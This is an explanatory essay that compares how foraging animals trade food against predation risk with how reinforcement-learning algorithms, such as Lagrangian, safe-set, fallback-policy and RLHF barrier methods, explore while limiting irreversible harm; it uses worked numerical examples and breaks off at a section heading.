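# Safe exploration under predation risk as a model for cautious learning agents

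## Why exploring is dangerous for animals and for learning agents

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unfamiliar environment by acting in it when some actions can cause irreversible harm. Biologists see this problem in animals that search for food among predators, and computer scientists see it in machines that learn by trial and error.

On a winter morning, a small bird can feed at a bush it knows, where seeds are few and cover is close, or fly to a clearing it has never visited. The clearing may hold plenty of food or none, and a hawk may hunt there. The bird risks being eaten if it goes and starving if it stays. If it never leaves the bush, it also never learns whether the clearing is better, so it could miss out on better food every day until spring. Caution about the hawk therefore increases both the risk of starving and the risk of never learning about the clearing.

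### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choices of this kind. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that makes decisions and an environment that responds to them. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment moves from its current state to a new one. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

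Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Barto (2019), in *Enriching behavioral ecology with reinforcement learning methods*, describe a foraging bird's problem as a Markov decision process, the standard term in both fields. The bird's energy level is the state, and the places where it could feed today are the actions. Its choice of place and chance together determine its energy level tomorrow, and the reward depends on whether it survives the day.

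Good policies look further ahead than the next reward. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there onwards if it follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and E is the average over chance outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 now.

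At the start the agent has no information about these values. If it always takes the action that looks best so far, it may settle on the first tolerable option and never find a better one, as the bird may settle on its bush. Designers therefore make agents explore. One common rule has the agent act at random now and then. Another has it treat anything it has not tried as if it were excellent. Many methods add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for trying things the agent has little data on.

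None of these rules accounts for danger. Dario Amodei and colleagues made this point in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of ways learning systems could cause accidents. In a video game, the worst outcome of a random move is a lost life or a lower score, but a robot helicopter that experiments with its controls can crash. They argued that more sophisticated exploration may be even worse, because an agent that consistently pursues a bad plan can do more damage than one that acts at random. Engineers often protect the helicopter with a fixed override that makes it climb whenever it gets too low. This works when there are few possible failures and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

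### When an error cannot be undone

Even a carefully chosen exploration rule can be dangerous, because the mathematical guarantees behind many such rules assume that the agent can always recover. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, identified this assumption as ergodicity, meaning that any state can eventually be reached from any other by following some policy. When ergodicity holds, an agent can explore by heading for the states it has visited least. Most physical systems violate it because they would break before they had explored enough to be useful.

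*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the problem to its smallest case, called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads permanently to high reward (Heaven) and the other to low reward (Hell), and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. It risks Hell if it tries an action and risks missing Heaven if it avoids one, so no learning rule can guarantee a good result. Some ways of scoring algorithms hide this failure because they compare an agent only with the best it could still do from its present position. An agent in Hell then scores perfectly, because every action open to it is equally bad.

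The agent needs information from outside its own trials. In Plaut and colleagues' solution, a mentor provides it. The agent asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has met, and otherwise relies on its own experience. They proved that, under standard assumptions, both the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help shrink towards zero over time. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) instead starts from a small set of states that the designers know to be safe. It assumes that safety varies smoothly from one state to its neighbours, and it moves outward only where it can infer from this that the next step is safe.

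That algorithm obeys a safety constraint, a limit on the harm an agent may cause or risk, stated separately from its reward. The agent may not break this limit, however much reward it would gain. The limit may forbid certain states outright, or it may set a harm budget, which caps the total or average amount of harm. The constrained Markov decision process is the usual formal version of a harm budget.

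### What a predator costs

Ecologists have mostly treated danger as something animals weigh against food. Lima and Dill's (1990) review of several hundred studies, *Behavioral decisions made under the risk of predation*, made this view central to the study of foraging. They observed that failing to find a meal or a mate on a given day may matter little over a lifetime, but few failures are as hard to recover from as failing to avoid a predator.

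They broke the risk into parts. Let α be the rate at which an animal encounters predators, d the probability that an encounter ends in its death, and T the time it spends exposed. The probability that a predator kills it in that time is then

1 − exp(−αdT)

The product αd is the predation hazard μ, the probability per unit of time that a predator kills the forager. Small hazards add up over time. If μ is 0.001 per hour, a bird that feeds in the open for eight hours a day has about a 0.8 per cent chance of being killed each day, and about a 51 per cent chance over ninety days.

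Lima and Dill separated the parts because animals can change each one. Black-capped chickadees sometimes carry food to cover before eating it, which cuts T. They do this more often when the item is large and the cover is near. Dark-eyed juncos appear to be in more danger in the dim light of early morning, and they began feeding in very dim light only if they could feed near cover or if their energy reserves were dangerously low. A model that gives each habitat a fixed μ therefore leaves out much of what the animal controls.

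The juncos' exception shows that the same danger can be worth accepting for one bird and not for another. A forager's best action depends on its energy state, which is its current reserves. What it loses by dying is its reproductive value, the number of surviving offspring it can still expect. McNamara, Houston and Collins use reproductive value as a common currency in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*. In their models, food is valuable only for the future offspring it makes possible, so it can be measured on the same scale as the risk of death.

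### Working backwards from dusk

Dynamic programming turns these quantities into a decision. It starts at the end, where the value of each state is known, and works backward, choosing the best action at each step assuming that every later choice will also be the best one.

McNamara and colleagues illustrate it with a vole that can stay under cover or come out for an item of food. The vole has reserves x, burns one unit per step, gains e units if it eats, and dies with probability z if it comes out. It should come out when

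V(x + e − 1) − V(x − 1) > z · V(x + e − 1)

where V is reproductive value at the next step. The left side is what the food adds to the vole's expected offspring. The right side is the chance of death multiplied by what death would cost.

In this invented example of the procedure, the food is worth two units and the chance of death is 10 per cent. The vole needs at least three units at dusk to survive the night. The vole's value is 1 if it has them and 0 if it does not.

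- In the last step before dusk, a vole with four units should stay in. It ends with three and a value of 1, against 0.9 if it comes out.
- A vole with three units should come out. If it stays it drops to two and dies in the night, so its value is 0, against 0.9 for the trip.
- One step earlier, a vole with two units has to make two trips. The first takes it to three units, which the previous line has already valued at 0.9, so its value now is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

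The calculation never has to list whole sequences of actions, because the value of the next state already sums up everything that follows.

Reinforcement learning rests on the same recursion, known there as the Bellman equation, which *Learning to Play* (2026) describes as defining the value of a state through the rewards of its successor states:

V(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

Here s′ is the next state. The vole's chance of survival, 0.9, reduces the value of the future in its sum, just as γ does in this one. But the designer usually uses the same γ for every action, while the vole's chance of survival depends on what it does. An agent with a fixed γ, and with no state or penalty that represents its own destruction, therefore assigns the same future value to the clearing and the bush.

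*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan et al., 2025) identifies a different problem. It argues that most solutions to the exploration problem measure reward and punishment in a single currency, so later gains can make up for early losses, and that this reasoning fails when damage destroys the learner. This objection only partly applies to the vole model, which also uses a single currency but handles death correctly, because a dead vole has a value of zero and can make no later gains. Unlike the vole, a new learner doesn't have the right value of z.

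In practice, the two fields use different methods. Frankenhuis and colleagues explain that dynamic programming requires the modeller to know the probabilities and rewards in advance, and to have few enough states to work through them all. Reinforcement learning has neither requirement because it estimates values from samples of experience. But backward induction only calculates the outcomes of fatal states, so no agent has to enter them. An agent that samples a simulator is just as safe if the simulator is accurate, while one that samples the real world has to survive the experiences it learns from.

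### Two literatures and a comparison

Both fields took dynamic programming from the mathematician Richard Bellman but used it for different purposes. Behavioural ecologists began to apply optimisation to animals in the 1970s, typically by modelling a forager that maximised its rate of energy gain. Two 1986 papers, one by McNamara and Houston and one by Mangel and Clark, promoted dynamic programming in the field. Researchers went on to apply it to food caching, fighting, migration and the choice of mating tactics (Hutchinson 2000). Lima and Dill urged researchers to treat predation as a determinant of behaviour from the outset. They listed exploration among the subjects that had received almost no attention from this perspective, and remarked that an animal can hardly learn its chances of escape by direct sampling.

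The phrase "safe exploration" was in use in computing by 2012, when it appeared in the title of a paper by Moldovan and Abbeel. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* included safe exploration in a short list of safety problems for AI in general, and called it arguably the most studied of them.

For most of this time the two literatures had little to do with each other. Frankenhuis and colleagues knew of no paper in behavioural ecology that explained reinforcement learning methods and compared them with dynamic programming. That has begun to change. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* showed that a simple model of animal learning can optimise sequences of behaviour much as dynamic programming does. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modelled the behaviour of mice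 near an unfamiliar object, using equations that include both a predation hazard and a reward for exploring.

A first comparison between the forager and the agent runs as follows.

| Forager | Learning agent |
|---|---|
| Food | Reward |
| Death | Irreversible harm, such as a wrecked robot or a state with no way out |
| Hunger | The cost of not acting |
| Predation hazard μ | Chance of irreversible harm per step |
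| Energy state | Part of the state |
| Reproductive value | Value function |

The comparison between animals and learning agents is loose in places, mainly because a machine has no hunger or offspring unless its designers write in something to stand for them. The word "constraint" does not have exactly the same meaning in both cases either. Lima and Dill objected to calling predation a constraint on feeding, since feeding could as easily be called a constraint on avoiding predators. They kept the word for things outside the animal's control, such as day length or gut size.

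The comparison is useful because an ecological model can serve as a test for a learning algorithm. The model specifies the food, danger and time available, so researchers can measure the algorithm against the best possible behaviour under those conditions. Suppose an agent takes the vole's place in the last step before dusk, with three units in reserve and a safety constraint that forbids any action with more than a 5 per cent chance of capture. The agent stays under cover and is certain to die in the night, although the trip would have given it a 90 per cent chance of survival. The constraint covers death by capture but not by starvation. If it covered death from any cause, neither action would meet the limit, and the trip would be the less deadly of the two.

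Real animals provide a different kind of evidence, showing which behaviour has worked over many generations. But McNamara and colleagues expect natural selection to produce simple rules that work well in the environments where they evolved and can fail elsewhere. For example, birds that prefer to incubate the largest egg will, in an experiment, try to sit on objects too large to be eggs. An animal's caution is therefore a guide for a machine only to the extent that the machine faces dangers like those that shaped the animal.

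Sometimes it is best not to explore at all. Frankenhuis and colleagues note that when feeding places are far apart or travel between them is dangerous, the effort or risk of looking for a better one may always outweigh the benefit. An agent whose exploration bonus ignores the danger of travel would still explore in these conditions.

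## How algorithms combine a bonus for novelty with a limit on harm

The simplest exploration bonus depends only on how often the agent has tried an action:

bonus = β/√n

Here n is the number of past tries of the action in the current state, and β is a constant that sets how much exploring is worth. The agent adds the bonus to its estimate of the reward and chooses as though the total were the true reward. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. If an unfamiliar action turns out well, the agent has found something better. If it turns out badly and the agent survives, the estimate falls, n rises, and the agent moves on to other actions.

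The bonus uses a square root because the average of n independent results typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so an agent needs four times as many tries to halve its error. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces the bonus to Chernoff bounds, which limit the probability that an average lies far from the true mean. A well-known variant, UCB1, uses √(2 log t / n), where t counts all tries of all actions. Because log t keeps growing, an action the agent has neglected slowly becomes attractive again.

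In problems with many steps, the bonus goes inside the Bellman equation. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) gives the standard form:

V(s) = maxₐ { R̂(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] + β/√n(s, a) }

where R̂ is the estimated reward. An agent that plans with this equation will cross familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one, because the bonus at the far end raises the value of every state on the way. As *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains, the one bonus covers uncertainty about the rewards and about where actions lead. The theory makes β proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so an agent that looks further ahead needs a much larger bonus.

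Researchers now use the same idea to train language models to reason. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) takes the count-based bonus as its theoretical basis, and *Count Counts* (2025) filters the bonus in three stages because an unfiltered bonus leads the model to explore aimlessly. These filters keep the bonus from overwhelming the main reward, but they are not designed to limit harm.

Suppose an agent has tried action A 100 times and estimates its reward at 1.0. It has tried action B only 4 times and estimates its reward at 0.9. With β at 1, the bonuses are 0.1 and 0.5, so A scores 1.1 and B scores 1.4. The agent chooses B, and if the estimates stay the same, it will keep choosing B until it has tried B 25 times in total.

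### A budget for harm and a price on it

A constrained Markov decision process gives each action a second number, the cost c, which measures harm. The agent looks for the policy π that

maximises J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]  subject to  J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where d is the harm budget. This is looser than a limit on every step, because less harm at one step can offset extra harm at another. That makes sense for wear on a motor. For a fatal fall it makes sense only as a statement about probabilities, since nobody can make up for a fall that has happened.

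The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the budget into a price. The Lagrangian form is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of danger: the reward that the agent must gain to justify one more unit of expected harm. The designer sets d, and the algorithm finds λ by trial. After each round it compares the harm with the budget and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c − d))

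where α is a small step size. Harm above the budget raises λ and makes dangerous actions less attractive in the next round. Harm below the budget lowers λ, though never below zero.

The outcome now depends on the estimate of harm. Suppose the agent estimates A's harm at 0.02 and B's at 0.05, and the limit is 0.10. Both estimates are under the limit, so λ stays at zero and the agent chooses B freely, although its estimate of B's harm is based on only four tries.

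### Optimism about reward, pessimism about harm

Many safe-exploration algorithms therefore treat uncertainty about harm in the opposite way from uncertainty about reward. A basic version works as follows.

1. Estimate the reward and the harm of each action, each with a margin of error that shrinks as data arrive.
2. Add the margin to the estimated reward, which gives an optimistic value.
3. Add the margin to the estimated harm, which gives a pessimistic value.
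4. Rule out every action whose pessimistic harm exceeds the limit, and choose the action with the highest optimistic reward from the rest.
5. Record what happens and recompute the margins. Actions whose pessimistic harm has fallen below the limit join the permitted set.

An agent that overestimates a reward wastes a few tries before correcting itself, but an agent that underestimates a harm may not get another try.

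Suppose the harm margin after n tries is 0.5/√n. It is 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B, so their pessimistic harms are 0.07 and 0.30. A limit of 0.10 on each action permits A and bars B. If B's estimated harm stays at 0.05, its margin must also fall to 0.05, which takes 100 tries. The agent has tried B only 4 times, and the limit forbids the other 96. Having few tries gives B a large novelty bonus, but it also gives B the large harm margin that bars it. The agent therefore never gathers the evidence that B is safe, a problem animals face too. If the agent did reach 100 tries, B's optimistic reward would have fallen to 1.0, and A would look better.

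A limit of 0.10 on average harm gives a different result. If the agent chooses B with probability p, it needs

0.30p + 0.07(1 − p) ≤ 0.10

so p can be at most 0.03/0.23, or about 13 per cent. A's unused allowance pays for the trials of B. These trials shrink B's margin, so the permitted share grows. By the time B has had 16 tries, its pessimistic harm is 0.175 and its share can rise to 29 per cent, even if A's figure stays at 0.07. The average limit escapes the trap, but it does so by allowing single trials whose pessimistic harm is three times the limit.

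### Why λ lets harm through during training

When λ is adjusted by trial, the agent exceeds the harm limit for a while before it settles into the 13 per cent mixture. Suppose the optimistic rewards and pessimistic harms stay fixed, λ starts at zero and α is 1. B is the better choice until λ passes about 1.3, where 1.4 − 0.30λ equals 1.1 − 0.07λ. Each round of B exceeds the limit by 0.20 and raises λ by the same amount, so the agent chooses B seven times in a row, bringing λ to 1.4. It then chooses A, which lowers λ by 0.03 a round. After four rounds of A, λ is below 1.3 and the agent returns to B. In the long run, it chooses B in about 13 per cent of rounds.

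In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found the same pattern in real training, where λ oscillates and overshoots and agents break their constraints as a result. They made λ respond to the size of the current excess and its rate of change, as well as to the running total. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this remedy has to be tuned carefully for each task. Their version continuously estimates the disturbances that push harm away from the budget and corrects λ for them. On a standard set of simulated tasks, it cut the rate of violations by up to 74 per cent and their size by up to 89 per cent. It also starts with a budget equal to the agent's current level of harm and tightens it gradually, so it tolerates some harm above the final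 budget early on, when the agent has learned least.

A single λ also gives harm the same weight in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a network to set a separate λ for each state, and adds a penalty term and a regression step to keep training stable.

In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) apply the budget to the exploratory move itself. Their algorithm, COX-Q, starts from the agent's usual action and picks a direction in which to vary it. While predicted harm is within the budget, it considers only reward when choosing the direction. Once predicted harm exceeds the budget, it excludes directions that would raise predicted harm or lower predicted reward. It then limits the length of the move to the remaining budget divided by the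 rate at which predicted harm rises in that direction. If 2 units of budget remain and predicted harm rises by 4 units per unit of movement, the agent moves at most half a unit.

COX-Q also corrects a bias in its harm estimates. An agent that seeks low harm tends to pick actions whose harm it has underestimated, so the algorithm discards the lowest predictions of harm and focuses on the worst outcomes, using a measure called conditional value at risk. Li and colleagues report that in simulated locomotion, navigation and driving, the agent achieved high returns for the amount of data used and kept harm under control while collecting it. They acknowledge that the algorithm fails to control harm when its harm estimates are unreliable, especially early in training.

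### Earlier methods with guarantees

Several older algorithms tried to keep the agent within its limit from the first step. SafeOpt (2015) tested only settings that were safe with high probability. It estimated safety with Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict an unknown function from nearby data and attach a margin of error. SafeOpt could jump from any setting to any other, but a robot has to travel through the states in between. The 2016 algorithm for finite Markov decision processes also required a safe way into and out of each state. Constrained policy optimisation (2017) instead kept each policy update small enough for its predictions of reward and harm to remain roughly valid. In the benchmark study *GUARD* (2023), methods of this family kept rewards high at the expense of safety, particularly on complicated robots, and Lagrangian methods were generally safer. DOPE (2022)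 combined optimistic estimates of reward with pessimistic estimates of harm. It had proofs of both safety and performance, but only for problems small enough to list every state in a table.

### Spreading safety from one place to the next

A simulated Mars rover is the clearest recent example of the five steps. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, by Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), the rover is given a model of how its moves change its position, but it must learn which ground is safe and which is scientifically valuable. It takes noisy measurements of safety and scientific value wherever it goes. Safety must stay above a threshold h at every step.

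Like the 2016 algorithm, the rover infers the safety of a place from its neighbours, which is how it breaks out of the A and B trap. The method assumes that safety changes by at most L per unit of distance. A cell at distance D from a visited one is then safe if

(lower estimate of safety at the visited cell) − L · D ≥ h

With L at 0.08 per cell, if a cell's lower estimate is 0.30 above the threshold, cells up to three steps away also pass the safety test. The algorithm's pessimistic set holds the cells that pass this test and that the rover can both reach and leave safely. Its optimistic set holds every cell that could still be safe. The rover stays in the pessimistic set and heads for the cell on the border with the optimistic set where the rover's uncertainty is greatest. When uncertainty is low enough everywhere in the pessimistic set, the rover stops trying to enlarge the set and seeks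 reward inside it, using optimistic estimates of that reward.

Murali and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe cell and eventually follows a nearly optimal policy among the cells it can safely use. Their method also reduces computing time by using weighted local averages, which take constant time per observation, whereas the time for standard Gaussian-process calculations grows with the cube of the number of observations. On Martian terrain where slopes steeper than 29 degrees were unsafe, their method took 0.79 seconds of computing and had no safety violations, while an older method took 10.73 seconds and had one. The reported numbers of certified safe states are 1,979 for their method and 674 for the older one, but the map had only 1,600 cells (40 by 40), so the larger figure cannot be a count of distinct cells on one map.

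The newer method needs less computation than the older one, but it enlarges the safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations. It suits a rover with a slow processor, but not a robot that must learn from few trials.

### Falling back on a safe policy

When there are too many states to list, the agent can carry a safe policy with it in place of a map of safe places. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy from a simulator or from old data. It performs poorly but stays within the budget. Before each action their algorithm, SOOPER, adds up

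harm so far + pessimistic harm of taking this action and then following the cautious policy

If the harm so far plus the pessimistic estimate of future harm is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 6, and discounting is negligible. An action with a pessimistic future harm of 3 is allowed, and one with 5 is not. The agent can explore places the cautious policy would never visit, as long as that policy could take over from there and keep total harm within the budget.

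The agent practises in a learned model of the world. A simulated run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid the takeover when it can safely earn more. The agent also receives a bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty, which leads it to states where new data would improve the model and so allow the agent to show that more policies are safe.

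Wendl and colleagues proved that expected harm stays within the budget in every episode with high probability, and that the average shortfall in reward per episode shrinks towards zero. In five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those in the initial training, SOOPER kept within the constraint throughout. They also trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the reward of its initial policy and kept to its safety constraint while learning. It measured uncertainty by the disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks. The experiment supports the method, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because the proof requires a reliable measure of uncertainty and ensemble disagreement isn't guaranteed to be one.

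### Constraints across many possible worlds

SOOPER needs weights for its bonus, and a poor choice can make the agent explore too much or too little. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removed the bonus. Their algorithm draws a set of possible models of the world, each consistent with what the agent knows, and accepts a policy only if its expected harm is within a slightly tightened budget in all of them. As data arrive, the models become more alike and the algorithm accepts more policies.

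Exploration becomes a second constraint, which requires the policy to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does so, the agent follows it. If no safe policy can meet the requirement, the agent stops exploring because it has nothing important left to learn safely.

The guarantee depends on at least one sampled model being close to the truth. If each sample has a 1 per cent chance of being close, the agent needs 299 samples to be 95 per cent sure that at least one is. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it needs about 3,000. In the formula that Vignola and colleagues use, this chance falls exponentially with the number of dimensions of the state, so the required number of samples can become very large. They report that far fewer are enough in practice.

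Using several models made the method safer in tests. On two simulated balancing tasks, the full method stayed within its constraint at every iteration, while a version that checked only the average model broke it on both. On a real race car, checking only the average estimate of harm led to worse collisions during training. The final policy is nearly optimal only among policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe changes, so the agent will not find a better policy if reaching it requires passing through unsafe ones.

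### Filters on permitted actions

When designers can write down which actions are permitted, the agent doesn't have to estimate harm. In Cai, Zhang and colleagues' *GUARDIAN* (2025), one component proposes actions without restriction, and another replaces each with the nearest permitted action before the agent acts. The agent's learned values also count only permitted future actions. The team proved that repeatedly updating these values makes them converge to the best values achievable with permitted actions.

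In a comparison on five Atari video games, this agent scored higher than one trained with a Lagrangian penalty, for example 1,346 against 846 on BankHeist. It also visited a wider range of states than the other safe agents. When Cai and colleagues tested it in unfamiliar critical situations, it eventually broke the safety rules, but its median time to a first violation was 9,634 steps, against 4,156 for the best alternative.

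Robots with continuous movements can use a geometric filter. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a controller that converts each proposed action into a movement along the boundary of the constraint and pulls the robot back if it drifts across that boundary. The controller requires a model of how the robot moves and a formula for the constraint. Both filters deal with a danger that the designers have already described, so neither would help a bird decide whether a hawk hunts in the clearing.

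### Safe exploration with human judgements

Companies train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one version, the model must become more helpful while its harmlessness stays above a threshold. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people may inspect or use the policies that arise during training, so these policies must be safe too. Some methods also run slightly altered copies of the model to see which changes people prefer, and these copies can be unsafe even when the model itself is safe.

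Their algorithm adds a barrier to the objective:

helpfulness + η Σ log(margin)

Here the margin is the distance between harmlessness and its threshold, η is a small constant, and the sum is over all constraints. The push away from the threshold is proportional to η/margin, so it is ten times stronger at a margin of 0.05 than at 0.5. The algorithm uses a pessimistic estimate of the margin and limits each update so that no margin shrinks by more than half. Chen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the model and all its altered copies stay within the limits throughout training.

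A test of the barrier method used a language model with 3 billion parameters, all frozen except for a small adapter with 8 adjustable numbers. Two other models stood in for the human judges. A Lagrangian method broke the safety constraint in 43.5 per cent of its iterations, while the barrier method never did. The barrier method raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, and the Lagrangian method reached 2.94, so staying within the constraint throughout training led to a smaller gain in helpfulness.

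The result may be hard to scale up. The number of human judgements in the guarantee grows with the eighth power of the required precision, so halving the permitted error multiplies that number by about 256. The constraint is on average harmlessness, so a model can satisfy it while giving some harmful answers.

### What the agent must know before it starts

Each guarantee rests on knowledge that the agent did not get from its own trials.

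| Method | What it needs at the start | What the limit covers during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Murali and colleagues | A safe set of starting states, known effects of actions, and a known bound on how fast safety and reward change | Every step |
| Wendl and colleagues | A trusted fallback policy and smooth dynamics, reward and harm | Expected harm in each episode |
| Vignola and colleagues | At least one policy that is safe, with room to spare, in every plausible world, and smooth dynamics | Expected harm in each episode |
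| Cai and colleagues | A correct rule for which actions are safe | Every action |
| Chen and colleagues | A starting policy with a margin on every constraint, and values that change smoothly with the policy | Average harmlessness of every policy run |
| Li and colleagues | Accurate estimates of harm | Expected harm, without control while estimates are poor |

Vignola and colleagues explain that some such knowledge is necessary because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the unknown dynamics. In practice, this knowledge comes from a simulator or old data, together with a bound on how far reality may differ from them. If that bound is too small, the true world may lie outside the set that the agent guards against, in which case the proof no longer applies.

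The smoothness assumption depends on a well-chosen L. If the designers set L too high, the rover certifies almost nothing beyond the cells it has visited, and if they set it too low, the rover may certify ground on the far side of a cliff. A fallback policy has a similar weakness, since it must be able to take over from any state that exploration reaches, including ones its designers never tested.

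An algorithm doesn't need a known safe start if it is allowed to cause some harm, as in the plain Lagrangian method. As Zhang and colleagues note, policies early in training are usually far from safe, and λ rises only once harm has exceeded the budget. This is acceptable when each violation is small and the agent can recover, but if a violation can be fatal, the agent needs another source of knowledge about what is safe, such as the mentor in Plaut and colleagues' work.

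## How foragers weigh food against danger across places and times

The weight on danger, λ, that a Lagrangian algorithm converges to depends on the harm budget its designer chose. Foraging theory derives this weight without a budget, from what food and survival add to an animal's future offspring, so it can show what λ should be in a given environment.

### The danger in each unit of growth

Take a young fish that must reach a certain size before it can breed. It can feed in either of two habitats, each with a growth rate g and a predation hazard μ. If it needs G more units of growth, it spends a time G/g getting them, and it survives with probability

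exp(−μG/g)

G is the same wherever the fish feeds, so the fish is most likely to survive in the habitat with the lowest μ/g, the hazard per unit of growth.

Suppose habitat A has g = 2 and μ = 0.02 per day, and habitat B has g = 5 and μ = 0.10. To gain 100 units, the fish needs 50 days in A or 20 days in B. Its chance of surviving that long is exp(−1), or 37 per cent, in A and exp(−2), or 14 per cent, in B. Survival is lower in B because the hazard is five times as high, while growth is only two and a half times as fast.

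If a disease adds a hazard of 0.05 per day in both habitats, survival falls to 3 per cent in A and 5 per cent in B. The fish should then move to B, because it would be exposed to the disease for 50 days in A but only 20 in B. B becomes the better choice once the added hazard passes about 0.033 per day. An animal that moves into the more dangerous habitat as danger rises everywhere may therefore be making the best choice it has. Abrams (1999) found that even a proportional rise in danger, which leaves the ranking by μ/g unchanged, can increase the use of the riskier of two habitats.

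The μ/g rule is optimal only if the fish gains nothing by breeding sooner and has no deadline. Ludwig and Rowe (1990) analysed the case with a deadline in *Life-History Strategies for Energy Gain and Predator Avoidance Under Time Constraints*. If winter comes in 30 days and there is no disease, the fish in the example cannot gain 100 units in A alone. It must spend at least 13 days in B, and its best chance of survival drops from 37 to 19 per cent.

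Gilliam and Fraser (1987) derived a version of the rule for the many animals that need a daily ration and can hide for the rest of the day. If the refuge is safe and the animal feeds at rate f at a site with death rate μ, a ration of R units takes a time R/f and adds μR/f to its risk. The animal should feed at the site with the lowest μ/f and spend the rest of the day in the refuge. A danger that is present everywhere, including in the refuge, doesn't change this choice because the animal is exposed to it all day, and such a danger favours speed only when finishing the task ends the exposure.

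Gilliam and Fraser tested the rule on young creek chub, a kind of minnow, in an artificial stream. The fish had a refuge and two feeding areas, with worms in the sediment as food and adult chub as predators. The rule predicts how much richer the more dangerous area must be before the young fish should prefer it. For example, an area three times as deadly must yield more than three times as much food. The fish changed areas at about the predicted point. In *Foraging and predator avoidance*, Gotceitas used juvenile bluegill sunfish to compare the rule with models based only on energy intake, and noted that the energy models commonly fail when sites differ in danger as well as food.

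Křivan and Vrkoč (2000), in *Patch Choice under Predation Hazard*, derived the same rule from reproductive value and found that time spent in a dangerous place can be a poor measure of fear. For example, an animal that loses 0.5 units of energy per hour in its refuge and gains 2 per hour in a food patch must spend 20 per cent of its time in the patch to keep its reserves steady, however dangerous the patch is. In their model, more danger instead lowers the level at which the animal holds its reserves. The model also has animals switch habitats all at once, which real animals do not do. Křivan and Vrkoč attribute this difference to their assumption that foragers know everything and react instantly.

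### When to leave a patch

A patch yields less as the forager empties it. The ecologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem has the forager leave when its rate of return falls to the average for the habitat. As *Taking fear back into the Marginal Value Theorem* points out, the theorem considers only energy. Joel Brown added danger in 1988. In Brown's model, a forager should stay in a patch until its harvest rate H has fallen to

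H = C + P + MOC

where C is the energy it spends on feeding, P is the cost of predation, and MOC is the missed opportunity cost, which is what it could gain by doing something else.

All three costs are in units of food per unit of time, so the model needs a way to turn the risk of death into food. Let V be the animal's reproductive value and V′ the amount that one more unit of food adds to it. Over a short time dt, feeding adds V′(H − C)dt to the animal's expected offspring. The risk of death subtracts μV dt, because the animal loses all of V with probability μ dt. Leaving aside other opportunities, the two are equal when H − C = μV/V′, and so

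P = μV/V′

The ratio V/V′ is the amount of food that makes up for one unit of hazard. If an animal expects 10 offspring (V) and one more unit of food adds 0.05 (V′), the ratio is 200. At a hazard of 0.01 per hour, the animal should need to gain 2 extra units of food per hour to accept the risk. The ratio is higher for a well-fed animal, which gains less from each extra unit.

Brown's condition lets researchers measure fear with a tray of sand and seeds. Seeds get harder to find as the tray empties, so the amount left, called the giving-up density, shows how fast the animal was harvesting when it quit. Suppose a gerbil harvests a tenth of the remaining seeds each minute, and its energy and opportunity costs come to 3 seeds a minute. It will leave a safe tray when 30 seeds remain. If it leaves an identical tray in the open when 50 seeds remain, its cost of predation there is 2 seeds a minute.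 Brown and Kotler called this extra return "hazardous duty pay" in the title of their review, *Hazardous duty pay and the foraging cost of predation* (2004).

*Patch Use by Gerbils in a Risky Environment* describes a test of four models in a large outdoor aviary. Gerbils left more food in the trays when barn owls were present and when the experimenter gave them dishes of extra seeds. The formula for P predicts the second result because extra food lowers V′. Brown's model fitted the results best.

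### The energetic equivalent of risk

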